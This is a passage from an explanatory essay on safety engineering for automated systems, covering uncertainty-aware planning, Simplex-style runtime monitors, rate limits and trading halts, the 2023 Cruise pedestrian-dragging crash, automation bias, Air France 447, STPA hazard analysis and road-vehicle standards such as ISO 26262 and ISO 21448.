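Suppose a person is estimated to be 1.5 metres to the side of a car's path. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation is 0.58 metres after one second, the chance that she is in the car's path is about 0.5%. After three seconds the standard deviation is 1.53 metres, and the chance is 16%. A planner that receives only "1.5 metres to the side" can't distinguish these cases and may keep its speed in both. A planner that also receives the standard deviation can slow down a little and check her position again.

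Passing uncertainty to the planner can make a vehicle too cautious. A planner that refused every path with more than a 1% chance of a collision in the next three seconds would brake for nearly everyone on the pavement. The calculation also takes time. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), which describes a design for junctions, treats real-time calculation as a requirement alongside collision avoidance. In a chain of separate stages, every stage must be able to receive uncertainty and pass it on. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) considers this much harder than measuring the uncertainty of one end-to-end network.

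*UncAD* (2025) describes a driving network that estimates how uncertain its map of the road is. Using these estimates reduced conflicts with the edge of the drivable area by 27%. A version that also used them to plan several alternative paths had 17% fewer collisions than the original network, but some of that gain may come from having alternatives to choose from, so the tests don't settle how much the uncertainty estimates help.

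Uncertainty can also be used to predict which plans will end in a collision. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares seven methods of doing this for a planner called UniAD. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a plan that collides as riskier than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. A popular method, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, scored 64%. Training several networks and measuring their disagreement scored 82%, and the best method scored 90%. Even a method that scores 90% can raise many false alarms, because most plans are safe.

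Those scores come from open-loop tests on recorded drives. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) argues that such tests hide compounding errors because they return the car to its recorded position at every step. It tests planners in a closed loop instead, and scales the predicted uncertainty to find out how much the accuracy of those predictions matters.

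Confidence estimates need to be accurate because a network can be confident and wrong. If a detector overstates its confidence, the planner may be less cautious than it should be. If the detector misses an object completely, as with the altered traffic cone, its list has no entry for that object to mark as uncertain.

### A simple controller that takes over

Neither method prevents a bad decision based on good data. To guard against one, engineers can pair a complex controller with a simple one, as in the Simplex architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. The complex controller, which might be a neural network, normally controls the system. The simple one does something basic, such as braking in a straight line, and engineers have verified it thoroughly. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can create a situation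 that the simple one couldn't handle. Runtime assurance is the general name for monitoring a system in operation and intervening like this.

The monitor has to act early enough. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* the distance to an obstacle, *T* the time between checks, *a* the hardest the complex controller could accelerate and *b* the deceleration the simple one can achieve. The complex controller may keep control until the next check only if

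d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 6, and is checked ten times a second, the monitor must take over at 9.7 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must take over at about 18 metres.

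Within its assumptions, this guarantee holds whatever the neural network does, so nobody has to understand the network to rely on it. But if *b* is set for a dry road, the monitor will take over too late on a wet one. A more cautious value would help, though it would also make the car keep a longer distance on dry roads. If the monitor takes *d* from the same detector as the complex controller, both will miss any obstacle the detector misses. Giving the monitor a separate radar would help with this.

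Aircraft use versions of this idea. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older, well-tested 747. The F-16 fighter has a system that compares its flight path with a map of the terrain and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Uber's engineers similarly disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe, which could have served as a simple second controller.

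### Rate limits and automatic halts

A rate limit restricts how much a system can do in a given time, whether or not an error has been detected. This lowers what Scharre calls the system's damage potential, the harm it could do before a person can correct it.

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files can delete 50 a second, and the staff need ten minutes to notice a mistake and stop it. By then it could have deleted 30,000 files. With a limit of six deletions a minute, it could have deleted only 60. However, a legitimate job of 10,000 deletions would take nearly 28 hours instead of just over three minutes. The limit also wouldn't help if the first file deleted was the important one.

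An automatic halt stops everything when a measurement crosses a threshold. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause interrupted the fall in prices. But people who know the threshold may act before the market reaches it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed traders who hurried to sell before they were locked in. Prices were falling for other reasons too, so it's hard to say how much the rule added to the fall.

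The five-second pause gave buyers time to return before trading resumed, while the Chinese rule gave sellers a reason to fear that they wouldn't be able to trade again that day. A halt works best when nobody loses much by waiting, which is true of a file store and of many markets but not of an aircraft in flight.

### The safe state: Cruise in San Francisco

A driverless car that detects trouble is meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, either where it is or somewhere else. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't the lowest possible.

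The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 shows the difference. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Koopman pieced together the sequence of events from the reports of an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
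| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Spinning wheels trigger a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled out of the traffic, as Cruise had programmed it to do. That response is reasonable if another car has scraped the door. The classification depended on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car had largely lost track of the pedestrian because she was so close that its own body hid her from much of the lidar's view. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

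The software could have used several signs to correct the error. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them as belonging to a trapped person. One wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. The software wrongly classified this as a problem with the car's own movement and stopped the car. Stopping was still the right action, because the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

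The car had also initiated a request for guidance from the remote centre, according to Koopman's companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). But the car started moving a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nobody had time to answer.

Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified after any collision, and that a car shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects, plausibly but only from the circumstances, that Cruise chose the quick manoeuvre because it had been heavily criticised for stranded cars blocking traffic. Blocking a lane for a few seconds seems a minor problem on a street with a 25 mph limit. But a stationary car on a motorway is a serious danger, and the stalled taxis in Wuhan show the problems caused when many cars stop at once.

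Stopping suddenly is risky, even when it is an automatic reaction rather than a planned response. Cummings reports that, after several deaths and serious injuries, American regulators are investigating Teslas that brake for obstacles that don't exist. Cummings also says no known solution prevents such false detections. An autonomous weapon may have no safe state, and UNIDIR warns that fail-safes for such weapons "may prove to be a pipe dream".

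### Human approval and human takeover

For certain decisions, Herpig recommends that a person always approve a model's output before it triggers anything else. In the airport scenario described earlier, a guard who compares each passenger's face with a passport would stop the cascade, because the passport is evidence that the models didn't use. If the guard saw only the low risk score, they would have no reason to object.

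Approval also takes time. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can review 120 an hour. A system that produces 2,000 decisions an hour would need 17 reviewers working at that pace, or one who spends less than two seconds on each decision. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who takes 30 seconds per decision would see about one error per eight-hour shift, and their attention would very likely slip.

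This slipping is part of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect aid for a simulated flying task. They monitored less well than people without the aid, missing events that it failed to flag and sometimes following its wrong advice even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The volunteers were students rather than pilots, but UNIDIR cites evidence that this bias has contributed to accidents in fields from aviation to medicine.

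UNIDIR concludes that teams of people and machines would not be enough "on their own" to prevent accidents with autonomous weapons. Automation can make an operator's job harder, because they have to work out what the machine is doing, often with little feedback and when time is shortest. UNIDIR also worries that operators could become scapegoats for systems they can't reasonably understand.

Herpig and Cummings disagree less than it first appears, mostly because they have different systems in mind. In a 2019 paper, Herpig calls for training against automation bias, lists the risks of human involvement as a subject for further work, and acknowledges that hypersonic missiles may leave no time for approval. Human approval is useful for decisions such as a prison sentence or the deletion of an archive, where a day's delay does little harm. Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for meaningful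 oversight, so safety has to depend more on testing before use.

#### Air France 447

People can also take control as a last resort when an automated system disengages. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew through ice crystals high over the Atlantic. The crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The aircraft's computers rejected the readings, whereas those on Qantas 72 had acted on false data. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

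The defence had worked in the computers, but the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, without knowing their speed. According to the French investigators, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

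A second plausibility check added to the confusion. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, on the assumption that such a low speed couldn't occur in flight, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

A handover can work, and crews have dealt successfully with similar losses of airspeed. But it requires a person to take over at a difficult moment with little preparation. The investigators found that the crew had not been trained to handle this failure manually at high altitude. Practice would help, as would a system that kept the aircraft steady for a while and showed the crew what had failed before handing over control.

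### Finding dangerous interactions before deployment

All these defences have to be designed before the accident they are meant to stop. In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers consider how each part could fail and trace the effects. This can miss accidents in which every part works. Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find those as well.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, and show the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. The table applies this to a command to pull over after a collision.

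| How a command can be unsafe | Pulling over after a collision |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car stays in a fast lane and another car hits it |
| A controller gives it when it is dangerous | The car moves with a person underneath |
| It comes too early or too late | The car moves before remote staff have looked |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops across two lanes, or keeps going although a wheel is spinning |

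The analysts then ask why a controller might do each of these things. In the second row, one answer is that it has classified a collision as a side impact. This leads to a requirement that the car not move until it has ruled out a person underneath. The requirement is easy to find in hindsight, but the analysis can't help if people remove the rows that make them uncomfortable. Some of Cruise's staff called this situation unrealistic even after it had happened.

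Leveson and others report that analysts using STPA have found dangers that older methods missed. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure how many accidents STPA prevents. The method takes experts' time. It also gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it to decide which of several hundred unsafe commands to fix first. The analysis covers only the connections that analysts include in their diagram.

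Larwood and colleagues propose a related analysis for teams of people and machines, which traces each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their invented example, a program recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who can't understand the recommendation in time. This single fault in presentation may lead the controller to follow the recommendation blindly or to learn to ignore the program. Larwood and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real system.

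#### What the road-vehicle standards require

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It requires manufacturers to analyse dependent failures, which include cascades and common-cause failures. If a safety argument relies on two components being independent, the manufacturer must look for links between them, such as shared power supplies or software, and show that it has dealt with any it finds. The standard uses "freedom from interference" to mean the absence of cascades between components that could violate a safety requirement.

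That standard would largely not have covered the Cruise crash, because the outside investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman refers instead to functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448 (2022). ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for some situations, such as a detector that can't recognise a person lying down. Manufacturers that follow it are expected to search for such situations, including ones they don't yet know about.

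ISO/PAS 8800, a specification rather than a full standard, was published in 2024 and adds guidance for AI components. It covers topics such as whether the training data represent real roads, how to argue that a trained model is safe enough, and how to monitor the model after release.

ISO 26262 gives numerical targets for random hardware failures. None of the three documents sets a limit on how often a neural network may miss a pedestrian, or on what share of those misses may affect braking. They instead require a reasoned argument, whose quality depends on the people who write and review it. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but the same miss rate could be harmless in a slow delivery robot and unacceptable in a lorry.

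### Why designers remove slack

Most of these defences work better with more time, but allowing more time is expensive. If cars 5 metres long travel along a motorway lane at 30 metres per second, the lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour with two-second gaps between them and 5,400 with half-second gaps. A company whose cars can follow that closely could more than triple the use of the road without building anything. It would benefit every hour, and the harm would appear only when a car braked unexpectedly and the one behind had no room to stop.

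Checks reduce availability in a similar way. Suppose a car has 20 independent checks, and each stops it needlessly once in 1,000 hours. The car then makes a needless stop every 50 hours. Its passengers might tolerate that, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars makes 20 needless stops an hour, which the city's traffic department might not accept. The company will want to loosen the thresholds or make its cars ask for help less often, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut. Each change may be reasonable and still leave less protection when a failure occurs.

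A trading firm that waits a second to check its prices loses business to firms that don't, so no firm has much reason to slow down alone. An exchange can remove this disadvantage by halting trading for everyone. Minimum following distances for driverless cars could work in the same way, although regulators would have to choose a distance that suits both cars with good brakes and cars with bad ones.

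Some slack takes few resources to add, especially when a system can undo its actions. If a file store keeps deleted files for 30 days, people have a month to notice that an agent has removed the wrong archive. This uses a little more disk space and doesn't slow the agent down. A collision can't be undone, so a car needs slack beforehand, as extra distance or lower speed on every trip.
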